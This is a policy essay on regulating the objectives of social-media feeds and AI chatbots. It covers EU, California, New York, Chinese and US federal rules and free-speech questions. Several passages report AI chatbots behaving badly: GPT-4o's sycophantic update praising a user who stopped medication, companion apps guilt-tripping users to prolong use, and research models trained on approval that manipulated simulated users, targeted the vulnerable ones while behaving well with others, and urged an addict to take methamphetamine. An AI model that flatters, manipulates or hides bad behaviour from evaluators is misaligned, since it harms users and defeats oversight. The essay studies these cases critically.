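The Commission replies that the DSA doesn't define what speech is illegal or require platforms to remove lawful posts. Companies choose their own measures, can respond to the evidence before the Commission makes a decision, and can challenge the decision in court. In the TikTok case, officials stressed that they were not asking the company to remove any videos.

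This answer works well for the February findings, since infinite scroll works the same way whatever the videos show. It is weaker for the November findings. The same loop produces long runs of cooking videos and long runs of videos about sadness, and officials had to decide that only some subjects become harmful through repetition. Psychiatrists helped them decide. A feed that follows users' stated preferences would not need a list of harmful subjects. But if the Commission judged TikTok's compliance by counting sad videos, it would be regulating lawful content indirectly.

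Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants binding design rules to follow the case against TikTok, and cites Amnesty International's research on how TikTok's feed draws children towards depressive and suicidal content. Clear rules would also reduce the Commission's discretion, because companies would know in advance what they had to change. Companies don't know exactly how officials measure a rabbit hole, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't design around them. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the Commission treats TikTok and its competitors alike.

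## Chatbot laws in California and New York

An assistant's objective affects the advice it writes, while a feed's objective affects which of other people's posts a user sees. A user who dislikes a feed's selection can keep scrolling, but an assistant gives one answer and the user never sees the others it could have given. Many young people ask for advice on personal matters. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Rand study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

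### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user wrote of having stopped taking medication and started a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you."

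OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains the model with several weighted reward signals, which score its answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

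In a hypothetical example, a user asks about a flawed business plan. An honest answer scores 0.70 on the main signal and has a 0.50 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.55 and has a 0.80 chance. Training favours the honest answer if the thumbs-up signal has a weight below 0.5 and the flattering one if the weight is higher than that.

These weights resemble those in a feed's formula, but they are used only during training. An engineer can change a feed's weight on comments and see the new order of posts at once, whereas changing a reward weight requires retraining the model, and nobody can be sure what else will change.

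OpenAI's checks missed the problem because most of them used similar measures of approval. Its automated tests of behaviour had good results, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results from users. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

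OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so an official who read only that document would have found nothing to correct. The faults were in the reward signals and the decision to launch.

### What sycophantic assistants do to users

Later experiments on people suggest that OpenAI's user trial was bound to mislead. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more neutral model. Those who got the sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

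Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more extreme and more certain in their views, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more and thought it was unbiased.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how chatbots try to prolong use by examining 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In roughly two in five, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. When the researchers reproduced these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, which a company that counted messages would have recorded as a success. Participants stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance,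 and enjoyment explained little of the effect.

There is less evidence of lasting harm. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT, including one with a deliberately engaging voice, for four weeks. People who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not control how long each person used it, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

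The clearest evidence about objectives comes from Marcus Williams and colleagues, who trained language models to win approval from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognize them and behave well with everyone else, so a regulator testing a chatbot with ordinary prompts could miss the worst behaviour. One of the trained models told a simulated user, a recovering addict, to take methamphetamine to get through a week's work. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of a chatbot bill, quotes that reply as a warning about chatbots that know a user's habits, but the reply is better evidence about training for approval.

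### Four bills in thirteen months

California enacted its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It requires operators to have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide, and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law does not address what the chatbots are trained to do.

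AB 1064 would have gone much further. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of any of six kinds of behaviour. Two of these were close to descriptions of what a chatbot optimizes for: prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs over accuracy or the child's safety, and optimizing engagement over the bill's safety requirements. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

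He had good reason, because no company could honestly promise that its chatbot was incapable of flattering a child. A language model can produce almost anything given the right prompt. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and other opponents pointed out that advice on healthy eating could encourage disordered eating in a user who hadn't told the chatbot about their eating disorder. They also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old about Santa.

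Newsom had promised to work on a replacement, and he signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) drops the test of what a chatbot is capable of and requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards under-18s, including excessive flattery, romantic interest and discouraging the child from taking breaks.

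New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October. The table compares the four bills, sorting their provisions by what they regulate.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 1119 | S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Suicide content; sexual images for minors | Self-harm, unlicensed therapy, violence and crime, sexual content | 14 behaviours, including flattery | Most of its 12 categories |
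| Design aims | None | Validation over accuracy; engagement over safety | None by name, but time limits and no notifications by default | Engagement over safety |
| Assessment and audit | Yearly report on suicide prevention | None | Risk assessment before release; audit every two years | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | None, but users can sue | Never took effect | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |

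California's AB 1064 defined sycophancy by what a chatbot prioritized. The later SB 1119 defines it by the chatbot's output, as praise "disproportionate to the context", which someone can judge by reading a conversation.

SB 1119 limits use more directly. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, gets no push notifications, and uses a chatbot that keeps no memories between conversations. Some exceptions apply at 16 and over. Most duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, so for six months California might not require even the reminder every three hours.

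#### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked.

| Subject | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| What the chatbot is | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has feelings; claiming a personal or professional relationship or authority over the user; deceiving minors about its mechanical nature |
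| How it talks | Presenting opinions as its own or making emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; raising the user's emotions unprompted |
| What it remembers | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before |
| Dangerous content | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; sexually explicit material |
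| What it optimizes | Engagement that overrides its safety guardrails |
| Additions | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general lists them in regulations |

New York's rules are stricter than California's and less carefully limited. California forbids excessive flattery and requires reasonable measures to prevent it, while New York forbids any flattery "at any point" in a conversation. If a 17-year-old in New York asks what a chatbot thinks of her poem, the chatbot may not frame its answer as its opinion. In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

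New York's memory rule is easier to check, because an auditor can see whether old information entered a new conversation. But it has no exception for safety. If a boy writes on Monday that he wants to die, the rule bars the chatbot from using that when he asks about painkillers in a new conversation on Tuesday. California's memory restriction does exempt information needed to keep the child safe.

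New York's law also reaches far beyond companion apps. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover homework tutors and coding assistants. The final text exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other subjects, so ChatGPT and its main competitors don't qualify.

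The text of the New York bill gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives 1 June instead, and notes that the governor attached a memo to the bill that could change the date.

### Proving a forbidden aim

New York's engagement rule is the only provision in either state, in force or soon to be, that names an objective for chatbots, but its wording makes it weak. It forbids features that "generate outputs that optimize user engagement" and override the chatbot's guardrails. However, optimization happens during training, over millions of replies, rather than in a single reply. The guardrails also appear to be the company's own, so a company with few guardrails has little to override. AB 1064 had instead referred to safety requirements in the bill itself.

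The attorney general could look for the aim in the company's records, such as staff targets, reward signals and their weights, user trial results, and the messages in which staff decided to release a model. The multistate case against Meta showed how useful such documents can be, although the states had to sue to get them.

The GPT-4o update would be hard to prosecute even with complete records. OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and its written policy opposed flattery. A prosecutor could show that the company had rewarded approval and ignored a warning from its testers, but proving that OpenAI had aimed for sycophancy or longer conversations would be much harder.

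Effects are easier to prove because an auditor would not need to know why the company changed its chatbot. Suppose an auditor submits the same 500 mediocre essays to the old and new versions, and independent readers find the praise excessive in 8% of the old replies and 24% of the new ones. The difference of 16 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The readers would still have to agree on what counts as excessive, and the test could miss a model that flatters only vulnerable users.

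SB 1119's audits might not include such a test. The auditor must report whether the company "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law, and describe how it tested its safeguards. A company could pass with a well-documented policy against flattery, like the one OpenAI had in April 2025. The full reports are confidential. The attorney general can get them only for cause, and the public will see a high-level summary. The first audits are due by 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

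States can also sue under older laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection statutes. Florida had already sued. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's case to serve as a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators what to prohibit. Like the states that sued Meta, these states can demand internal documents without first proving that the company had a forbidden aim. They may settle before a court decides what the law requires.

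### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The main ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long romantic exchange with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued Character Technologies and Google for wrongful death and other claims. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

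On 21 May 2025 Conway refused, saying she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the companies had compared the chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts had protected. Conway asked how the chatbot was similar to them. People speak to players through the characters they write for a game, but the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that she left the question for later in the case.

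Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI settled a lawsuit in January 2026. Character.AI had already barred minors from its chatbots by then, so lawsuits had changed what teenagers could use well before any state's restrictions on flattery took effect.

In the case, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued against protecting chatbot output as speech on the grounds that a language model generates text statistically, without human intent or a purpose to express anything. No one at Character.AI wrote or approved what the chatbot told Sewell.

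EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a chatbot's output reflects choices by the people who build it and the people who use it. They warned that without protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticize it. FIRE, a free-speech group, made a similar argument. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that, whatever one thinks of chatbots, the alternative to protection is a government that decides what they may tell people.

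That warning is persuasive, but it doesn't require treating the chatbot or its developer as the speaker. The Free Speech Center reports that Conway held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". A ban on criticizing the president would violate that right whoever the speaker was. *Lamont*, the case about foreign propaganda sent by mail, shows that a court can strike down a law for violating this right even when the company delivering the material isn't expressing anything.

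Classifying a chatbot's output as speech would not settle a case like Garcia's either. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter and rejected her First Amendment defence. She had pressed her suicidal boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself. If a person can be liable for such words, a company can hardly claim immunity because its software produced them.

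The question is back in court in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment against a claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

#### Specifications and editors

Judge Davila called a personalized feed a mirror of the user's interests and distinguished it from the content standards that a platform's staff write for everyone. An assistant trained to a written specification looks more like the standards. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution reflect human judgements about honesty, harm and tone. A newspaper editor makes similar judgements in a style guide and instructions to reporters. Some developers already use this argument. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI claims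 that developing a model is itself expressive.

The comparison is limited because an editor can read an article before it appears, while the developer sees almost none of the assistant's replies in advance and may disapprove of many. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether anyone has made an editorial choice when a company lets a language model determine what "hateful" means. A developer that writes a detailed specification has a stronger claim to have made such a choice than one that gives a one-word instruction, because it has written down more of the choices itself.

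Training on users' approval is much closer to Davila's mirror. When GPT-4o praised a bad plan because people tend to click thumbs-up on praise, it departed from OpenAI's stated views. A court might therefore protect the specification but let a state regulate the approval signal. But training combines all the signals in one model, so banning one would also change how the assistant expresses the developer's own judgements.

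A state could still restrict the data without dictating any reply, and SB 1119 may do so. It bars companies from using personal information from a child's chats except as necessary for a few purposes, such as providing the service the child asked for. If a child's ratings count as personal information and training isn't necessary to provide the service, the rule forbids training on those ratings. The legislature probably had advertisers in mind, but this provision comes closest to addressing the cause of the GPT-4o episode.

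#### Which provisions are at risk

No court has ruled on either new chatbot law. NetChoice sued New York in November, but over the state's feed law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). OpenAI, the largest company, supports SB 1119 and so is less likely to challenge it, but other companies still could.

The bans on outputs are content-based, since an official has to read a reply to know whether it contains flattery or an opinion. If the output counts as speech, or if users have a right to receive it, most of these bans would face strict scrutiny. The bans on encouraging suicide are the most likely to survive, because the harm is grave and the rule is narrow. New York's ban on opinions is the least likely, because the state would have to explain why a 17-year-old may read a columnist's opinion of a novel but not a chatbot's.

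California's time limits avoid judgements about content, but DLA Piper (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal court blocked Virginia's daily limits on minors' social media use. Parents could change Virginia's limit too. Even the duty to assess risks is legally uncertain. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a similar duty in an earlier California law on children's online privacy, because it made companies give the state their opinion on which content might harm children. SB 1119 requires companies to assess harms from using the chatbot, including severe emotional harm, and these are hard to assess without considering what the chatbot tells children.

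Both laws also affect adults, because a company must give the children's version to any user whose age it hasn't established. In New York, an adult who refuses an age check gets an assistant that can't remember conversations about their health from previous days.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would replace lists of forbidden behaviour with a general duty to act in the user's interests. Jack Balkin of Yale proposed in 2016 that the law treat some online companies as "information fiduciaries". People tell doctors and lawyers their secrets and can't easily judge the advice they get, so the law forbids these professionals from exploiting them. Balkin argued that many users depend on digital companies in the same way, and that a state could impose similar duties without violating the First Amendment.

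Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed this into a duty of loyalty that covers design as well as data. It would bar companies from designing products or using personal data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The duty would cover a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving, even if no law specifically banned that tactic.

The idea fits assistants better than feeds. A feed serves users, people who post and advertisers at once, while a person who asks an assistant about a rash or a divorce is in much the same position as a client. A loyal adviser would tell the owner of the flawed business plan about its flaws.

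Lina Khan and David Pozen raised several objections to Balkin's proposal in 2019, two years before Khan became head of the Federal Trade Commission. Directors of most large American companies already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. Companies that depend on targeted advertising profit from the conduct that a duty of loyalty would forbid, so the duty would either destroy their business or, as Khan and Pozen suspected, mean very little. They feared that its reassuring label would distract legislators from breaking up dominant companies or changing how they make money.

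Balkin has given a fairly good answer to the first objection. Directors have no duty to break the law for shareholders, so a statute could put users first. The strength of the second objection depends on the product. A company that sells subscriptions has less reason to prolong each conversation than one that sells advertisements, but it still needs customers to renew, and Cheng's participants preferred the model that flattered them.

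Loyalty is also vague. If a lonely teenager talked to a chatbot every evening and said it helped, a court would have to decide whether a loyal company should cut her off. The comparison with professionals also doesn't remove the constitutional problem, because in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection.

Drafts of California's SB 1119 described by CalMatters (2026) would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. That is a duty of care, which requires a company to avoid harming people but not to put their interests ahead of its own. The final law omits this duty but contains some narrow rules of loyalty. A chatbot may not tell a child that a purchase is necessary to continue their relationship, and its operator may not use personal details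 from the child's chats to target advertisements. A regulator can check compliance with both rules from the company's records without deciding what is best for the child.

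## Rules that name the values an AI system must serve

China's government and the Trump administration have named values that AI systems should serve, whereas California and New York list things a chatbot may not do to a child. China's rules apply to feeds and chatbots offered to the public, while the Trump administration's rules apply only to language models that federal agencies buy.

### China's recommendation rules

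In April 2018, Chinese regulators closed Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app, for vulgar content. Its owner, ByteDance, also runs Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized for putting technology ahead of "socialist core values" and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

The next year the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted a rule that algorithms should steer people towards "mainstream values". In practice this meant approved material on subjects such as Xi Jinping Thought and the country's economic development, according to The Star's *China’s Internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’* (2019).

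The CAC and three other agencies then wrote detailed rules for recommender systems, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The table summarizes the articles most relevant to what these systems optimize for, based on DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

| Article | What a platform must do |
|---|---|
| 6 | Uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy", the official term for uplifting, supportive material |
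| 8 | Check its algorithms regularly, and not set up models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending |
| 11 | Present mainstream material on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups |
| 14 | Not manipulate rankings or trending lists to influence public opinion or evade supervision |
| 16 | Tell users the basic principles, purposes and main workings of its algorithms |
| 17 | Let users switch off personalization, and choose or delete the tags that describe them |
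| 18 | Not lead minors into online addiction |
| 24 | Register the algorithm and file a self-assessment, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilize people |

A platform could comply with Article 6 by raising the ranking scores of approved posts, but the article doesn't specify by how much. Article 11 is much easier to enforce because an official can open the app and look at the trending list.

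Article 8 comes close to forbidding an objective, but it doesn't define addiction. Officials could apply it to almost any feed that ranks by predicted engagement, or to none. The largest fine for breaking it is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a negligible amount for ByteDance. The closure of Neihan Duanzi probably better explains why companies obey.

Article 14 bars a company from controlling trending lists to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires it to use the same lists to present official values. The two rules are compatible only if promoting official values doesn't count as influencing public opinion. Users who turn off personalization no longer get content based on the company's predictions about them, but they still get the front page that Article 11 requires.

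The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the first 30 entries in its algorithm registry in August 2022, including ones for Douyin and WeChat. The public entries are short descriptions that don't include the algorithms' weights. Officials can learn far more because companies must give them data and technical help during inspections.

### From feeds to chatbots

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require chatbots offered to the public to uphold socialist core values, and they forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. They also require companies to prevent discrimination and to keep minors from relying on the service too heavily. An earlier draft would have required everything a chatbot wrote to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version requires companies to take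 effective steps to improve accuracy.

In February 2024 a government standards committee set numerical thresholds for these duties. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't comply by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

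These thresholds are more exact than anything in the American chatbot laws, but they measure whether answers fit the official view, so a false answer can pass. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Censored training data could explain some of this, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between questions asked in Chinese and in English. That suggests the companies' choices under Chinese rules also mattered.

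#### Companion chatbots

The 2023 measures offered little guidance on chatbots that imitate people (IAPP's *China's new AI rules*). The CAC and four other agencies issued separate rules for such services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

China's December 2025 draft came closer to naming a forbidden objective than New York's law does. It barred companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. It also required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A design goal is as hard to prove in China as in New York, but Chinese officials can see a company's records without winning a lawsuit.

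The same draft barred content involving illegal religious activity or threats to national security, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft did not cover products for users overseas. A Chinese company could therefore have kept selling overseas users a companion that would be illegal in China.

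Officials also give the final rules both purposes. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest alongside individual rights, while Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) emphasizes users' emotional dependence. The rules are less than five months old, so it is too soon to tell whether users have become less dependent.

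### What changed on Douyin

In November 2024 the CAC and other agencies began a three-month campaign against harmful uses of algorithms. Its targets included feeds that trap people in narrow interests, rigged trending lists, prices that vary with a customer's data, and delivery apps that set couriers unsafe deadlines. Companies first had to check themselves against an official list of problems.

The following year, Douyin opened a public website about its recommender system. According to the site, Douyin ranks videos with the same basic formula as X and Facebook. Like other large apps, Douyin had already added an option to turn off personalization around the time the 2022 rules took effect. The website and the option are signs of compliance, but they don't show how many people turn personalization off or whether feeds have become more varied.

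The clearest change for users came in September 2021, before the 2022 rules, when Douyin set a 40-minute daily limit for users it knew to be under 14 and locked them out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Such limits work better in China because apps must verify people's real identities, but these checks also make it easier for the police to find out who wrote a post.

It is harder to know how much political material the rules have added. Yingdan Lu and Jennifer Pan studied Douyin's trending videos from before 2022 and found that government-linked accounts had made a large share of them. Most of those videos were not about politics, and they looked more like celebrities' videos than official news. Douyin may therefore have already been doing what Article 11 later required.

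### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed an executive order on AI purchases on 23 July 2025. Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) contains the full text, which sets two conditions for any large language model that a federal agency buys:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty.
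- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order's main example was a real failure. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people because the model had been changing the race of historical figures such as America's Founding Fathers. An agency that requests a picture of the Constitutional Convention has good reason to want an accurate one.

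The definition of DEI covers much more than that failure. It includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so an official could object to a model that merely explains research on them. All the order's examples of ideology are ideas that the president's party opposes, which is odd for a rule about neutrality. The Brennan Center (2025) predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

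Vendors can meet the neutrality condition by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results, so a developer that openly tells its model to take a certain position might still qualify. The order also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But at the signing, Trump urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

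#### How the duty shrank

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), turned the order into instructions for agencies. Agencies must require every vendor to provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses, they can also ask about training, system prompts, content filters, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. They should avoid demanding the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it.

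OMB set no pass mark for neutrality. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the government, then had to write a contract clause. Its first draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that a model followed the two principles. The second draft, in June 2026, dropped "commercial efforts" and required contractors to ensure that it did (Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*).

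Vendors objected that many of them only resell or host other companies' models. Palantir, which does this for many agencies, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for a model it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. A contractors' coalition wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Will (2026) reports both comments in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

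GSA largely gave in. The final clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, no longer bans partisan judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. In 2023, China's regulators had likewise retreated from requiring a result to requiring an effort.

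Jessica Tillipman, a professor of procurement law who had considered the earlier requirement unworkable, greeted the change with "Hallelujah." Other critics were less relieved, because the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and feared officials could use it to reject companies whose content they disliked.

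The broader language also survives at the Pentagon, which on 20 October sent its buyers contract templates based on both original principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the army may have to meet two different standards.

### What a government may demand as a buyer

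A government has to choose what it buys, and it may control its own speech. A chatbot on a tax agency's website speaks for the agency, so the agency can keep it from discussing politics. If the US government ordered every company to restrict its chatbots this way, the order would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions lies between these two cases. It bars the government from using a benefit to make people give up rights. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government forbid family planning projects from using federal money to give abortion advice, because clinics could still give it in separate projects. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. That rule controlled what the groups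 said even in work the government didn't fund.

The executive order looks more like *Rust* on paper, because a vendor can give agencies a neutral version of its model and sell any other version to the public. A vendor can do this easily with a system prompt. But the order requires agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and GSA's clause covers training. Few companies would train a frontier model twice, so a duty that covers training could change the model every customer gets. A court might still uphold that duty, since the contract wouldn't require the company to sell everyone the same model, and doing so would be a commercial decision.

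The government would clearly go too far if it refused a suitable model because the vendor's public chatbot had criticized the president. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a rubbish hauler who had criticized the county, the Supreme Court held that officials generally may not end a contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

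Retaliation can be difficult to prove, as Anthropic found in 2026. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company insisted on some restrictions. After Anthropic refused a final demand in February, the Defense Secretary attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology" and excluded it from the department's supply chain as a security risk.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, during which the Pentagon awarded it a $200 million contract. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't authorize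 the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech question.

Katsas gave little weight to the Secretary's rhetoric. Two months later, Judge AliKhan treated Trump's repeated attacks on ABC as strong evidence of retaliation. The cases differ because Anthropic had turned down a specific contract term, while ABC already held its licences.

The ruling helps the government if a vendor rejects a neutrality clause, but it doesn't settle whether such a clause is constitutional, because the Pentagon's term concerned how it could use Claude rather than what a model may express. Nobody has yet tested a neutrality clause in court.

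### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Neutrality in a language model has at least three plausible meanings, all of which researchers have tested: treating mirror-image requests alike, keeping the model's own opinions out of its answers, and giving answers that people on both sides consider fair.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models treat opposing political views equally. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Another model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. With this many pairs, a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The choice of topics and judging model could affect the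 scores more than chance does.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its graders looked for five faults, including personal opinions, one-sided coverage and language that inflamed the user's position. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so it would not reassure an agency planning to use the model for policy analysis.

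Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly every model as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a slant. When the researchers told models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted. Developers can therefore reduce perceived slant fairly easily, although answers that seem fair can still be wrong.

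The order's two principles may conflict. Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones and found that the models tended to lean left, even though they had tried to keep political statements out of the data. Flaws in the data could explain some of this lean. But if one party's voters are more often wrong about some question, a truthful model will agree more with the other party on it, and a buyer has to decide whether that counts as bias.

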